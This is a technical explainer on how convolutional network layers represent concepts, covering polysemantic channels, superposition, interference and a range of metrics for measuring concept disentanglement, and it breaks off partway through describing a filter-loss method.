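# Disentangling concept representations in convolutional network feature maps

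## How a convolutional layer stores concepts

A convolutional neural network is a computer model, used mostly for images, that passes a picture through a stack of layers, each of which detects patterns in the output of the layer before it. Training determines these patterns by adjusting the numbers inside each layer until the network's final answers are right, so people have to find out afterwards what a layer detects. Early layers detect edges and textures, and later ones detect wheels, snouts and whole animals. The parts of a layer rarely match one-to-one with the things people have names for. Disentangling concept representations is the attempt to produce such a match, or something near it, so that "beak" or "red" has its own place inside a layer, which people can read and change without disturbing the rest.

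### The layer output and its two readings

A filter is a small array of weights that slides across a layer's input and produces a number, called an activation, at each position. The activation is high where the filter's pattern is present. One filter's activations form a grid, h positions high and w wide, called a feature map. A layer with d filters produces d feature maps, and these d by h by w numbers make up the layer's output. The part of the output that comes from one filter is a channel, which many authors also call a "filter", "unit" or "neuron". *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an interactive article about an image classifier, pictures the output as a cube with two axes for position and a third for channels. Deep layers usually have around 256 or 512 channels, according to *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018).

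In a simple example, a layer has 3 channels and a 2 by 2 grid, and the input picture shows a bird's beak at the top left, a wheel at the bottom right and nothing elsewhere.

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (beak) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right (wheel) | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each column, reshaped into a square, is a feature map showing where one filter fired. Each row is a vector of length 3 that holds the layer's entire output for one patch of the image. The same twelve numbers can therefore be read as d feature maps or as h·w vectors of length d. Collins and colleagues flatten the block into a table like this one, treat each row as a point in a space with one dimension per channel, and look for clusters of points.

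An analyst who adds up a row can see how much a patch mattered but not which detectors were responsible, and adding up a column hides where in the picture the detector fired. Individual cells keep both kinds of information, but *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* counts tens of thousands of them in a real layer, far too many for a person to inspect.

### Concepts as directions

Here, a concept is a property of images that people can name or recognise. In *Relating Input Concepts to Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Xie, Sarker and colleagues (2017) give the pointy ears, paws and whiskers of a cat as examples. This definition depends on people, and what a trained layer detects need not match it. GoogLeNet, the classifier in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, has several floppy-ear detectors that differ in droopiness and length, and no language has separate words for them.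 In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) prefer to define a feature without reference to people, as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Their definition is more faithful to the network but much harder to check.

A concept vector is a list of d weights, one per channel, that gives the direction in which activations move when the concept is present. The reading for a concept at some position is the dot product of its vector and the activations there, which is the sum of each activation times its weight. In the toy layer, the wheel excites channels 2 and 3 equally, so its concept vector, scaled to length 1, is (0, 0.71, 0.71). The wheel reading is 4.24 at the bottom right and 1.41 at the top left, where there is only a beak.

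Elhage and colleagues argue that networks represent concepts as directions because they consist mostly of linear operations, so a filter in the next layer can pick out a direction in one step, whereas a more complicated code would take several. If two concepts are present at once, their vectors add, each scaled by the concept's strength. But Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that networks often represent concepts as curved shapes with several dimensions, which a tool that looks only for straight lines will describe badly. Most methods for separating concepts inside a convolutional layer still use directions as an approximation.

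### Distributed concepts and polysemantic channels

In the toy layer, the wheel is a distributed concept because the layer uses two channels to represent it. Channel 2 is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to two or more unrelated concepts, in this case beaks and wheels. "Distributed" describes a concept and "polysemantic" describes a channel, though the two properties are easy to confuse.

*Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) compared single filters with combinations of filters in AlexNet, an early image classifier. It used over 60,000 images labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes. For each concept, it compared the best single filter with a learned weighting of all the filters in the layer. In the last convolutional layer, the weighting did at least as well for 75.7% of concepts at marking the concept's pixels, and for 88.1% at detecting whether the image contained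 the concept. The exceptions were mostly rare concepts or very small objects, which provided too little data to learn a good weighting, so they are weak evidence that those concepts are stored in a single filter.

The number of filters needed to represent a concept depends on the concept and the task. For marking a concept's pixels, performance peaked at 8 filters for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For classification, performance on most categories levelled off by about 50 filters. A later paper, *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), uses one filter, 16 filters and all filters as three baselines. Using more filters doesn't guarantee an accurate detector. When Xie and colleagues picked the best set of filters for each object in 800 scene photographs, the overlap between the area the set responded to and the object averaged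 only 0.315, where 1 is a perfect match.

Concepts also often shared filters. About 15% of AlexNet's first-layer filters were the best available filter for at least 20 concepts in the pixel-marking task. Some sharing was unavoidable, because the task had 682 concepts, or 10.7 for each filter in the layer. A shared filter also need not be polysemantic. One filter in the last layer served "sheep", "horse" and "cow", but it seems to detect a single concept, the torso of a grazing animal. By contrast, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to excite it contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets separately, and no shape that cats and cars have in common.

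### Superposition

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) give two causes of polysemantic channels in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*. One is that there may be no reason for a network's concepts to line up with its channels. According to Elhage and colleagues, there is some reason in a convolutional layer, because the activation function (usually ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero) acts on each channel separately and so distinguishes the channel axes from other directions. But they say this only encourages concepts to line up with channels and doesn't guarantee it.

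The other cause is superposition, in which the layer stores more concepts than it has channels by giving them directions that are not at right angles. Elhage and colleagues define a linear representation as being in superposition when WᵀW has no inverse, where the columns of W are the concept vectors. This is always the case if there are more columns than channels. They trained very small networks to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features seldom appear together, so they seldom interfere with each other. A large space also has far more nearly perpendicular directions than perpendicular ones.

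As Elhage and colleagues acknowledge, it is unclear how much of this applies to real networks. The best-known example in a convolutional network comes from InceptionV1, where Olah and colleagues found that one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car signal over channels that mainly detect dogs. This example is suggestive, but it is only one circuit, and they did not compare the number of concepts with the number of channels.

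A layer can have polysemantic channels without superposition. The toy layer has three channels and only two concepts, yet channel 2 still mixes them. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites work on this "incidental polysemanticity", in which features overlap even though the network has enough neurons to keep them apart. The distinction matters in practice because a layer can in principle store every concept separately only if it has enough room. The term "superposition" is also used more loosely, though. *Local vs Distributed Representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024), for instance, applies it whenever a neuron responds to several unrelated patterns.

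### Interference

The false wheel reading of 1.41 at the beak is interference, the change in one concept's reading that another concept's presence causes. Suppose concepts A and B have concept vectors a and b of length 1. If A is fully active and B is absent, the activation vector is a, and the reading for B is

b · a = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between them. At 90 degrees the reading is 0. At 60 degrees it is 0.5. At 30 degrees it is 0.87, so B looks almost fully present in an image that does not contain it. In the toy layer the beak vector is (0.89, 0.45, 0), the angle to the wheel vector is about 72 degrees and the cosine is 0.32. The beak has strength 4.47, and 4.47 times 0.32 gives the stray 1.41.

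An angle of thirty degrees is plausible. Between the vectors that Fong and Vedaldi learned for marking pixels, the cosine was 0.86 for "wheel" and "bicycle" and 0.81 for "dog" and "cat". These cosines compare the detectors' weights, not their activations, so they are only a rough guide to how much one concept would affect the other's reading. The sign of the dot product also matters. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) singles out positive dot products as harmful because they produce spurious activation. A ReLU can remove a negative reading.

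A different linear reading can sometimes avoid this leakage. In the toy layer, reading channel 3 alone gives 3 at the wheel and 0 at the beak, but ignores half of the wheel's signal. In general, if WᵀW has an inverse, a set of linear readings recovers every concept exactly, however small the angles between concept directions. Real activations are noisy, though, and small angles still make the readings less accurate. In superposition no such set exists, so some concept will always leak into the reading of another. The network then has to rely on concepts being rare and on its nonlinear steps to filter out the leakage.

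### Why people want separation

Ideally, we could look at a channel and say what it means. Colin and colleagues tested whether mixing concepts in single neurons makes this harder, using 560 participants and 80 neurons from ResNet-50, a standard classifier. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated either a single neuron or a direction across many neurons, and nine that barely activated it. They then picked which of two new images belonged with the first set. The experimenters had computed each direction from the 300 images that most strongly activated the corresponding neuron. Participants found the directions significantly easier, most of all in the deepest layers. For each neuron, the experimenters used only the direction that most often dominated among ten candidates, so the result shows that a direction people can understand exists, but not that all ten would make sense to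 them.

Tracing a decision is even harder. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, a single weight represents 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider one at a time. *MonoQPM* (2026) describes how features with several concepts also affect the final scores in classifiers that assign a few features to each class. When any one of the concepts appears, such a feature raises the score of every class that uses it, including classes that do not share that concept.

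Overlapping concept directions do the most visible damage when they are used to edit a network's activations. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) took an image generator trained on celebrity faces and pushed its activations along the "necktie" direction. This added neckties, but also moustaches and eyeglasses. They also trained a classifier for blond hair on photographs, after stamping a date on 40% of the blond examples and 0.5% of the others and adding white boxes that tended to accompany the stamp. The classifier learned to use the stamp as a shortcut. Subtracting the ordinary "timestamp" direction made it only slightly better on stamped images and significantly worse on clean ones, because the subtraction also removed concepts that overlapped with the stamp. Because the researchers planted that correlation, the experiment is weak evidence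 of how bad the damage usually is.

### Ways to give concepts room

The most direct remedy is to reserve a whole channel for each concept. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) describes a training penalty that pushes each filter in a high layer to respond to a single pattern at a single place in the image. If this worked perfectly, each channel would represent exactly one concept, which *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) uses as its example of a fully interpretable code.

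A looser approach reserves a group of channels for each concept. In *Learning Deep Bilinear Transformation for Fine-grained Image Representation*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2019) sort 256 channels into 16 groups, so that channels for a bird's head are in one group and channels for its wings are in another. A concept can still be distributed across channels, but only within its group.

Another approach leaves the concepts spread across channels and changes the axes. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) replace the channels with weighted mixtures of them, and rotate these new axes during training until chosen concepts lie along chosen axes. They do this because a channel that fires for "airplane" may not hold all, or even most, of the layer's information about airplanes.

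Other methods sort the rows, which correspond to positions. *Interpretable and Accurate Fine-grained Recognition via Region Grouping* (2020) compares the vector at each position with a small dictionary of part vectors and softly assigns the position to one of K object parts. The factorisation by Collins and colleagues likewise produces a few heat maps, one for each concept it discovers. Sorting positions can separate concepts that occupy different places, but it cannot separate a beak from its colour, because both occupy the same place.

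Finally, one can add columns. Hesse and colleagues replace a mixed channel in a finished network with new ones, each fed mainly by the earlier channels that matter for one concept, without changing the network's output. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) does the same without class labels. In the toy layer, channel 2 would be split into a beak channel with 2 at the top left and a wheel channel with 3 at the bottom right. Their sum would equal the original channel.

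"Dividing feature maps" can therefore mean three different operations, all of which appear in the literature: partitioning the channels into blocks, dividing the positions of the grid, and breaking one mixed map into several. The term "feature map" is also ambiguous. Collins and colleagues use it for the whole layer output, while Xie and colleagues use it for the grid of a single channel. From here on, a feature map is always the grid of one channel. "Grouping" means partitioning the channels, "dividing by region" means dividing the positions, and "splitting" means replacing one mixed channel with several new ones.

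## Measuring how far concepts interfere

Researchers have proposed more than a dozen ways to measure how well a layer separates concepts. These measures often give conflicting results for the same network, mostly because they measure different things. Some compare a channel with a concept, some compare concepts with each other, and some check for copies of a concept in the rest of the layer.

### Overlap with labelled regions

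The best-known measure scores each channel on how well it outlines a concept. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used Broden, the image collection that *Net2Vec* later drew on, whose labels mark most concepts pixel by pixel. For each channel, they found the activation level that only the top 0.5% of positions in the whole collection exceeded. They enlarged each feature map to the size of the labels and marked the area M where the activation reached that level. Then they compared M with the area L that carries a concept's label, adding up over the images:

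IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

IoU stands for "intersection over union". If a channel marks 100 pixels, the concept covers 200 and the two areas share 60, the union is 240 pixels and the IoU is 0.25. Bau and colleagues called a channel a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04. A layer's score was the number of concepts with at least one detector.

In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, human raters accepted 71% of the labels that this procedure gave to interpretable channels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few labels for simple patterns. A channel that detects something outside Broden's vocabulary scores nothing. When a channel passed the threshold for several concepts, Bau and colleagues kept only the best match, so the count does not show which channels are polysemantic.

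Bau and colleagues' most important experiment tested whether single channels are more interpretable than random mixtures of channels. Earlier work had found no difference. They took the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, f(x), and multiplied them by a random rotation matrix Q. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, and partial rotations produced smaller losses. Yet the rotation destroyed no information. If g is the rest of the network, then g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)), so a network that undoes the rotation in its next step gives the same answers. A network can therefore classify just as well when its channels are less interpretable.

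A rotation also preserves every angle between activation vectors. The concepts in the rotated layer were therefore exactly as close to each other as before, but they no longer aligned with the channels. The number of detectors measures this alignment, and it can change a lot while interference between concept vectors stays the same.

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) finds the numbers unimpressive. The best examples in the original paper reach an IoU of only about 0.3, and the paper gives no reason for setting the threshold as low as 0.04. Even in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of channels pass that threshold for any concept. Only about a quarter of the concepts match any channel, yet up to 37 channels match "airplane".

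The low scores that draw complaints are partly a result of how the score is calculated. A channel marks 0.5% of all positions, however common the concept is, so a colour that covers 10% of all pixels cannot score above 0.05, even if every pixel the channel marks has that colour. The 37 airplane channels are a more serious problem, because finding one of them reveals very little about where the rest of the layer's information about airplanes is.

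### Hits and false alarms

A simpler way to check a supposed detector is to compare how often it fires when the object is present and when it is absent. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, did this with 721,536 images that AlexNet had classified correctly. For each unit, they looked for the class and threshold with the highest "informedness", the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate.

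They compared this with two popular measures, which turned out to be misleadingly high. One takes the 60 images that excite a unit most and finds the share that belong to a single class. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if this share was above 0.75. But the 721,536 images average about 720 per class, so all 60 could belong to one class even if the unit responds weakly to more than 90% of that class.

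The other measure compares the unit's mean activation for a class, μ_A, with its mean for all other images, μ_¬A:

(μ_A − μ_¬A) / (μ_A + μ_¬A)

Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 for 10% of the images in its class and for 0.1% of all other images, and is silent otherwise. Its mean activation is 1 for its class and 0.01 for the other images, so its selectivity is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. Yet the unit misses 90% of its class, and it fires for about 720 images from the 999 other classes but only 72 from its own.

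Gale and colleagues found that even the most selective units in AlexNet had a poor hit rate, a high false-alarm rate, or both. The same was true of units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that earlier work had labelled object detectors using Network Dissection. They conclude that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. That may be right for whole object classes, but the test is harsh for smaller concepts, because a channel that responds only to snouts would still fail as a detector for any one breed of dog.

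### Angles between concepts

None of the measures so far compares one concept with another. Chen and colleagues do this with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors. They take a set of images for each concept and average the cosine over all pairs of images. Here d_pq is the average between images of concept p and images of concept q, and d_pp is the average within concept p. The normalised ratio is

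Q_pq = d_pq / √(d_pp · d_qq)

A ratio near 1 means that images of two different concepts are about as similar as images of the same concept.

For example, suppose a layer has two channels and there are two images of each concept. The images of concept A give the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and those of concept B give (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The four cosines within A, including each image with itself, are 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 1, which average 0.9. The cosines within B also average 0.9. The four cosines between A and B are 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.96, which average 0.54. The ratio is 0.54 / 0.9 = 0.6.

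Adding 3 to every activation doesn't change the distances between the four points, and a straight line separates A from B exactly as well as before. But all four vectors now point in nearly the same direction from the origin, so the ratio rises to 0.99. Chen and colleagues warn about this effect themselves, and it makes a high ratio hard to interpret unless the layer's mean is subtracted first.

For seven everyday concepts in a ResNet-18, the average ratio was 0.94, and whitening reduced it to 0.35. Training an ordinary network with an extra penalty for failing to classify the seven concepts from the layer's first few channels reduced the ratio only to 0.85. A layer can therefore support good concept classifiers while its concept directions remain far from perpendicular.

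Distances between classes prove little about how far concepts interfere. In a small study, *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) compared 100 images each of cats, dogs and cars in ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. They used cosine distance and several other measures, including KL divergence, which measures how far one image's pattern of activation departs from the average pattern of a class. By every measure, images were closest to their own class, and cats were closer to dogs than to cars. But they looked only at the layer just before the classifier, where training pushes classes apart, and they call their findings "indicative rather than conclusive". These distances also can't show whether cats and dogs are close because they look alike or because the network confuses them.

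### Purity as a ranking

Chen and colleagues also measure purity, using the AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. The AUC is the probability that a random image with the concept gets a higher activation than a random image without it, so it is 0.5 for a useless channel and 1 for a perfect one. For example, if three images with beaks get activations of 5, 3 and 2, and three without get 4, 1 and 0, the image with the beak has the higher activation in 7 of the 9 possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.78.

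The AUC doesn't require a threshold, but it can miss interference. In the toy layer from the previous section, channel 2 has activations 2 (beak), 0, 0 and 3 (wheel) at the four positions. The AUC depends only on the order of the activations, and the wheel's is the highest, so channel 2 has a perfect AUC for wheels even though it also responds to beaks.

AUC also depends on the comparison images, and a high average against many unrelated concepts can hide complete confusion with one similar concept. Chen and colleagues compare each concept with 79 others. Suppose every concept had the same number of images. If a channel ranked airplanes and birds above everything else but did not separate them from each other at all, its AUC for airplanes would be (78 + 0.5) / 79, or 0.994.

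The AUC of one channel contains no information about the others. Channel 3 in the toy layer also has a perfect AUC for wheels, but someone who mistook it for the wheel channel and deleted it would leave the wheel perfectly visible in channel 2.

### Impurity scores

In *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) proposed two scores that measure how much information about a concept appears where it shouldn't. They intended the scores mainly for concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then use those predictions to predict the class.

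The oracle impurity score starts with a table. The entry π(i, j) is the AUC that a small nonlinear classifier achieves when it predicts the label of concept j from the network's representation of concept i. A second table does the same using the true label of concept i. If airplanes usually come with sky, knowing that there is an airplane helps to predict sky, and a network should not lose marks for that. With k concepts, the score is

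OIS = (2 / k) · ‖π(network) − π(labels)‖

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose there are two independent concepts. The true label of one predicts the other with an AUC of 0.5. If each learned representation predicts the other concept with an AUC of 0.7, two entries differ by 0.2 and the score is 0.28. A score of 0 means that each representation is exactly as informative about the other concepts as the true label would be.

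To test the score, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built two artificial representations of five concepts. In both, a concept's value was between 0.95 and 1 when the concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 when it was absent. In the pure version, the exact value within the range was random. In the impure version, they divided each range into 16 slots and used the slot to encode the state of the other four concepts. The oracle score rose from 4.7% for the pure version to 22.6% for the impure one, while four established measures of disentanglement changed by less than half a percentage point. The score clearly detected the impurity but captured only part of it, because it counts only what its classifier finds. Each number in the impure version reveals all five concepts, so by the formula a classifier that recovered everything would have produced a score of about 75%.

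The niche impurity score covers information that several representations hold jointly. For concept i, the "niche" is the set of representations whose correlation with the true label of i is above a threshold β. A classifier then tries to predict concept i from everything outside the niche. The score is the resulting AUC, averaged over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1:

NIS = ∫₀¹ (1/k) Σᵢ AUCᵢ(β) dβ

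The score should be 0.5 when nothing outside the niche is informative. In the test above it was 0.66 for the pure version and 0.72 for the impure one, so its absolute value means little when the concepts are correlated. Averaging over thresholds causes another problem. If a representation's correlation with its own concept is only 0.6, it drops out of its own niche at every threshold above 0.6. The classifier may then use it, and this use counts as leakage in the score.

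Later work found problems with both scores. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) found that the niche score was negatively correlated with leakage in its test, when the correlation should have been positive. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) compared models that relied to different degrees on evidence from the wrong part of the image, and neither score distinguished between them. This second result is a weaker criticism, because both scores compare predictions with labels and were not designed to examine where in the image the evidence came from. Researchers still use both scores, for instance in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026).

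Using the oracle score, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found concept whitening as impure as methods that use no concept labels, or worse. Chen and colleagues had found its axes generally purer than single filters or ordinary concept vectors. Both results can be true because the studies measured purity differently. Chen and colleagues tested whether an airplane axis ranks airplanes first. The oracle score also penalises the axis for containing information about other concepts, and its nonlinear classifier can detect relationships that remain after whitening has removed the correlations. The images also differed, with Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues using simple computer-generated shapes.

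### Whether an accurate probe has found its concept

Many of these measures depend on a probe, a classifier that learns to detect a concept from a layer's activations. The weights of a linear probe serve as the concept vector. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) argues against the usual practice of taking a probe's high accuracy as a sign that its vector represents the concept.

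Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes on a late layer of ResNet-50 for 148 kinds of object. For each kind, such as "horse", they trained a probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then collected images without horses that the probe had classified as "horse", and trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other images without horses. Although the second probes were trained without any images of their target objects, they detected those objects with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The cosine between the two probes' concept vectors averaged 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". The researchers conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on things that accompany the concept, such as pasture.

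The experiment is weaker than it looks because the second probe was trained to pick out images that the first probe had classified as "horse". Such a probe will tend to recover the first probe's direction, whatever that direction represents. The selection therefore passed some information about real horses to the second probe and partly explains the high cosine similarity between the two directions.

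In another, more convincing test from the same paper, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced each test image's background with a random scene that did not contain the concept. They also measured how much of the positive evidence for the concept came from inside the object's outline.

| Probe | Accuracy | Accuracy with random backgrounds | Share of evidence inside the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
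| Difference between the mean activations | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Trained to match object outlines | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Ordinary classifier, one weight per channel | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Object outlines, one weight per channel | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.23 |

The ordinary probe's accuracy falls almost to chance when the background stops helping. The unnatural look of the pasted images may explain some of that drop, but the probes trained on outlines were tested on the same images and lost much less accuracy. Both among probes with one weight per channel and among the rest, these outline probes had the lowest accuracy on normal images and the highest on random backgrounds. In most cases, probes with one weight per channel also did better on both alignment tests than probes with a separate weight for every position, which suggests that the layer stores concepts by channel.

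For their third kind of measure, they flip an image, add noise or swap the background, and record how a layer's activations change. The score is 1 minus the share of that change that lies along the concept vector. Most probes scored above 0.95, but a random direction in a space with 10,000 dimensions would score about 0.99, because almost any change is nearly perpendicular to it. The ordinary probe's 0.94 for swapped backgrounds is poor by comparison. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that a low average cosine between different concept vectors can similarly easily arise by chance, although a high one is a bad sign.

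### Containment and disentanglement

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, separate two questions that have been treated as one here. Containment is whether a concept is stored only in the directions assigned to it, and disentanglement is whether those directions are free of other concepts. They test each property with two classifiers. In the table, the subspace is the set of directions assigned to concept Y, and Y′ is some other concept.

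| Measure | Definition | Good value |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy for Y inside the subspace | High |
| Leakage | Accuracy for Y outside the subspace | Low |
| Purity | Error rate for Y′ inside the subspace | High |
| Interference | Error rate for Y′ outside the subspace | Low |

"Purity" here is an error rate on a different concept, not an AUC, and "interference" is the damage to Y′ from erasing Y. In the toy layer, suppose we assign channel 3 to wheels. Retention is perfect, and erasing the channel does no harm to beaks, so the wheel is well disentangled from the beak. But the other two channels still reveal the wheel, so leakage is as bad as it can be, and the wheel information is not at all confined to channel 3.

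Naowarat and colleagues found the same situation in BERT, a language model. They looked for the subspaces that represent the gender and profession of people described in short biographies. An ordinary linear classifier and LEACE, a method designed to erase concepts, both found subspaces with full retention, but only the LEACE subspaces had little leakage. The same concept could therefore be read from more than one subspace, and finding one is little evidence of how the model uses the others.

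The measures are also asymmetric. The one-dimensional gender subspace carried little information about 28 professions, while the profession subspace carried a good deal about gender. In HuBERT, a speech model, enlarging the subspace for a speaker's identity from 40 to 700 dimensions improved containment but let in more information about the sounds being spoken. LEACE guarantees no leakage on the data it was fitted to, but it leaked on new data.

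BERT and HuBERT are the only models in the study, and neither processes images. The definitions apply unchanged to a convolutional layer, but the results may not hold there. The redundancy is at least plausible in such a layer, given the 37 airplane channels.

### Effective interference

Cosine similarity treats every overlap as equally important, even if the two concepts never appear together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that takes this into account. They assume that a layer's activations are a sum of concept vectors, each multiplied by a strength z that varies from input to input. The effective interference between concepts i and j is the average of their overlap weighted by both strengths:

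I = (dᵢ · dⱼ) · E[zᵢzⱼ] = ρ · π · M

Here ρ is the cosine between the two vectors, π is the fraction of inputs on which both concepts are active, and M is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. If one pair has a cosine of 0.8 and is active together on 0.1% of inputs, and another has a cosine of 0.2 and is active together on 20%, then with M equal to 1 for both, the interference is 0.0008 for the first pair and 0.04 for the second. The second pair interferes 50 times as much even though its cosine is lower.

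Costa and Tolooshams tested this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Most of their experiments used Pythia-160M, a small language model, and a dictionary of 16,384 vectors, about 40 of which were active at a time. During training, the overall overlap between the vectors rose, but effective interference fell from an early peak because the vectors that were active together moved apart while the others could overlap. Anyone tracking only the cosines between vectors would have wrongly concluded that interference was increasing.

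A positive effective interference means only that two components reinforce each other in the sum, which may be harmless or even useful. Positive and negative values can cancel, so a total near zero does not mean the interactions are weak. The result also depends on how we obtain the strengths. In the toy layer, the beak and the wheel never share a position, so the effective interference is 0 with their true strengths. But a dot product gives a false reading of 1.41 for the wheel at the beak. If we use the dot products as strengths, this false reading counts as activity and the effective interference becomes 0.95. Costa and Tolooshams tested other language models and raw images of handwritten digits, but no convolutional layers.

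### What a sound test needs

Geometric measures such as the similarity ratio or effective interference show how much concepts could interfere with each other. They need to be paired with a test of where else the information is stored, such as leakage. Even then, a classifier may find a copy of the wheel information in channel 2 that the rest of the network never uses. Finding out whether the network uses a copy requires changing the channels assigned to the concept and checking whether the network's output changes as it should and its handling of other concepts stays the same.

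Under Freiesleben's definition, part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing or changing it alters the concept's role in the prediction. The evidence from Network Dissection looks weak by this standard. When a follow-up study removed units, performance on the affected classes fell by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane channels would probably do little harm, but this does not follow, because if the channels are redundant, removing a few would have a small effect and removing all of them could have a very large one. An intervention is only informative if it covers every place where the leakage test found the concept.

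Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used interventions to compare two concept bottleneck models trained on images of simple shapes. One model expressed each concept as a probability between 0 and 1, and the other as an unrestricted number. The models had similar accuracy, both for the concepts and for the final classes. The researchers then corrected randomly chosen concepts, replacing the model's prediction with the true answer. As expected, this improved accuracy in the first model, but accuracy fell significantly in the second, which also had much higher impurity scores. Because the two models needed different methods of correction, the researchers repeated the comparison with two models of the unrestricted kind that differed only in the size of the final classifier. The model with the smaller classifier had higher impurity, and again, only the model with higher impurity got worse when corrected.

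## One channel for one concept

Bau and colleagues showed that a random rotation can remove most of a layer's interpretable channels without destroying any information. Ordinary training therefore puts little pressure on a network to keep a concept in a single channel. Two early methods add this pressure through a term in the training objective that rewards each filter for responding to only one thing.

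A channel that holds only one concept needs little analysis. Its feature map shows where the concept is and how strongly the network detected it, and setting the map to zero removes the concept if no other channel encodes it. To use a concept vector, by contrast, an analyst has to collect labelled images, train a probe and check whether the probe learned "horse" or "pasture".

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, use such channels to explain individual predictions. For any one image, the layers after the last convolution behave like a weighted sum of activations, because each ReLU is either on or off. If each feature map has only one peak, a single number can stand for the whole map, and the score for a class becomes roughly

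y ≈ g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + … + g_d x_d + b

where x is the strength of each channel and g its weight for this image. An explanation can then state that a head filter contributed 2.32% of the score and a feet filter 0.72%. The same sum exists for an ordinary network, but nobody can say how much of a mixed channel's share belongs to the head. People do still have to look at each filter once and name its part, because the training uses no part labels.

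### Templates for a single part

*Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) aims to make each filter in a late layer respond to one part of one category, such as a cat's head, and stay inactive otherwise. Because the training images have only category labels, the paper specifies the feature map a good part detector should produce for each possible position of the part, and trains the filter to produce maps like these.

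An n by n map has n² + 1 templates. All but one are positive templates, each with its peak at a different position. If D is the number of steps from a position to the peak, counting horizontal and vertical steps, the template's value there is

t = τ · max(1 − βD/n, −1)

Zhang and colleagues set β to 4 and τ to 0.5/n². Each template except the last has a value of τ at its peak, which falls to zero a quarter of the map's width away and reaches its minimum of −τ at half the width. The last template is for images without the part and is −τ everywhere.

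Suppose a filter on a 3 by 3 map responds to a cat's head at the top left and, less strongly, to a leg at the bottom right. The table leaves out the constant factor τ.

| Row of the map | Activations | Template for top left | After the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 1, 0 | 1, −⅓, −1 | 4, 0, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 0, 0 | −⅓, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0, 2 | −1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The strongest activation, 4, selects the template with its peak at the top left. The network multiplies the map by this template, position by position, and replaces negative results with zero. This step, called the mask, removes the activation at the leg. On a map this small the mask keeps a single position, while on a 14 by 14 map it keeps up to 25 positions in a diamond around the peak. The mask stays in place after training. It always uses a positive template, even if the image contains no cat, because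 the correct label isn't available when the network is in use.

### The filter loss

The mask hides the leg from later layers, but the filter still responds to it, so the filter loss is meant to change the filter itself. The loss uses the fit between a map x and a template T, defined as the sum of their products over all positions. In the example, in units of τ, the fit is 4 − ⅓ − 2 = 1.67 for the top-left template, −3 for the bottom-right template and −7 for the negative template. Without the leg, the fit to the top-left template would be 3.67.

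An exponential turns each fit into a probability:

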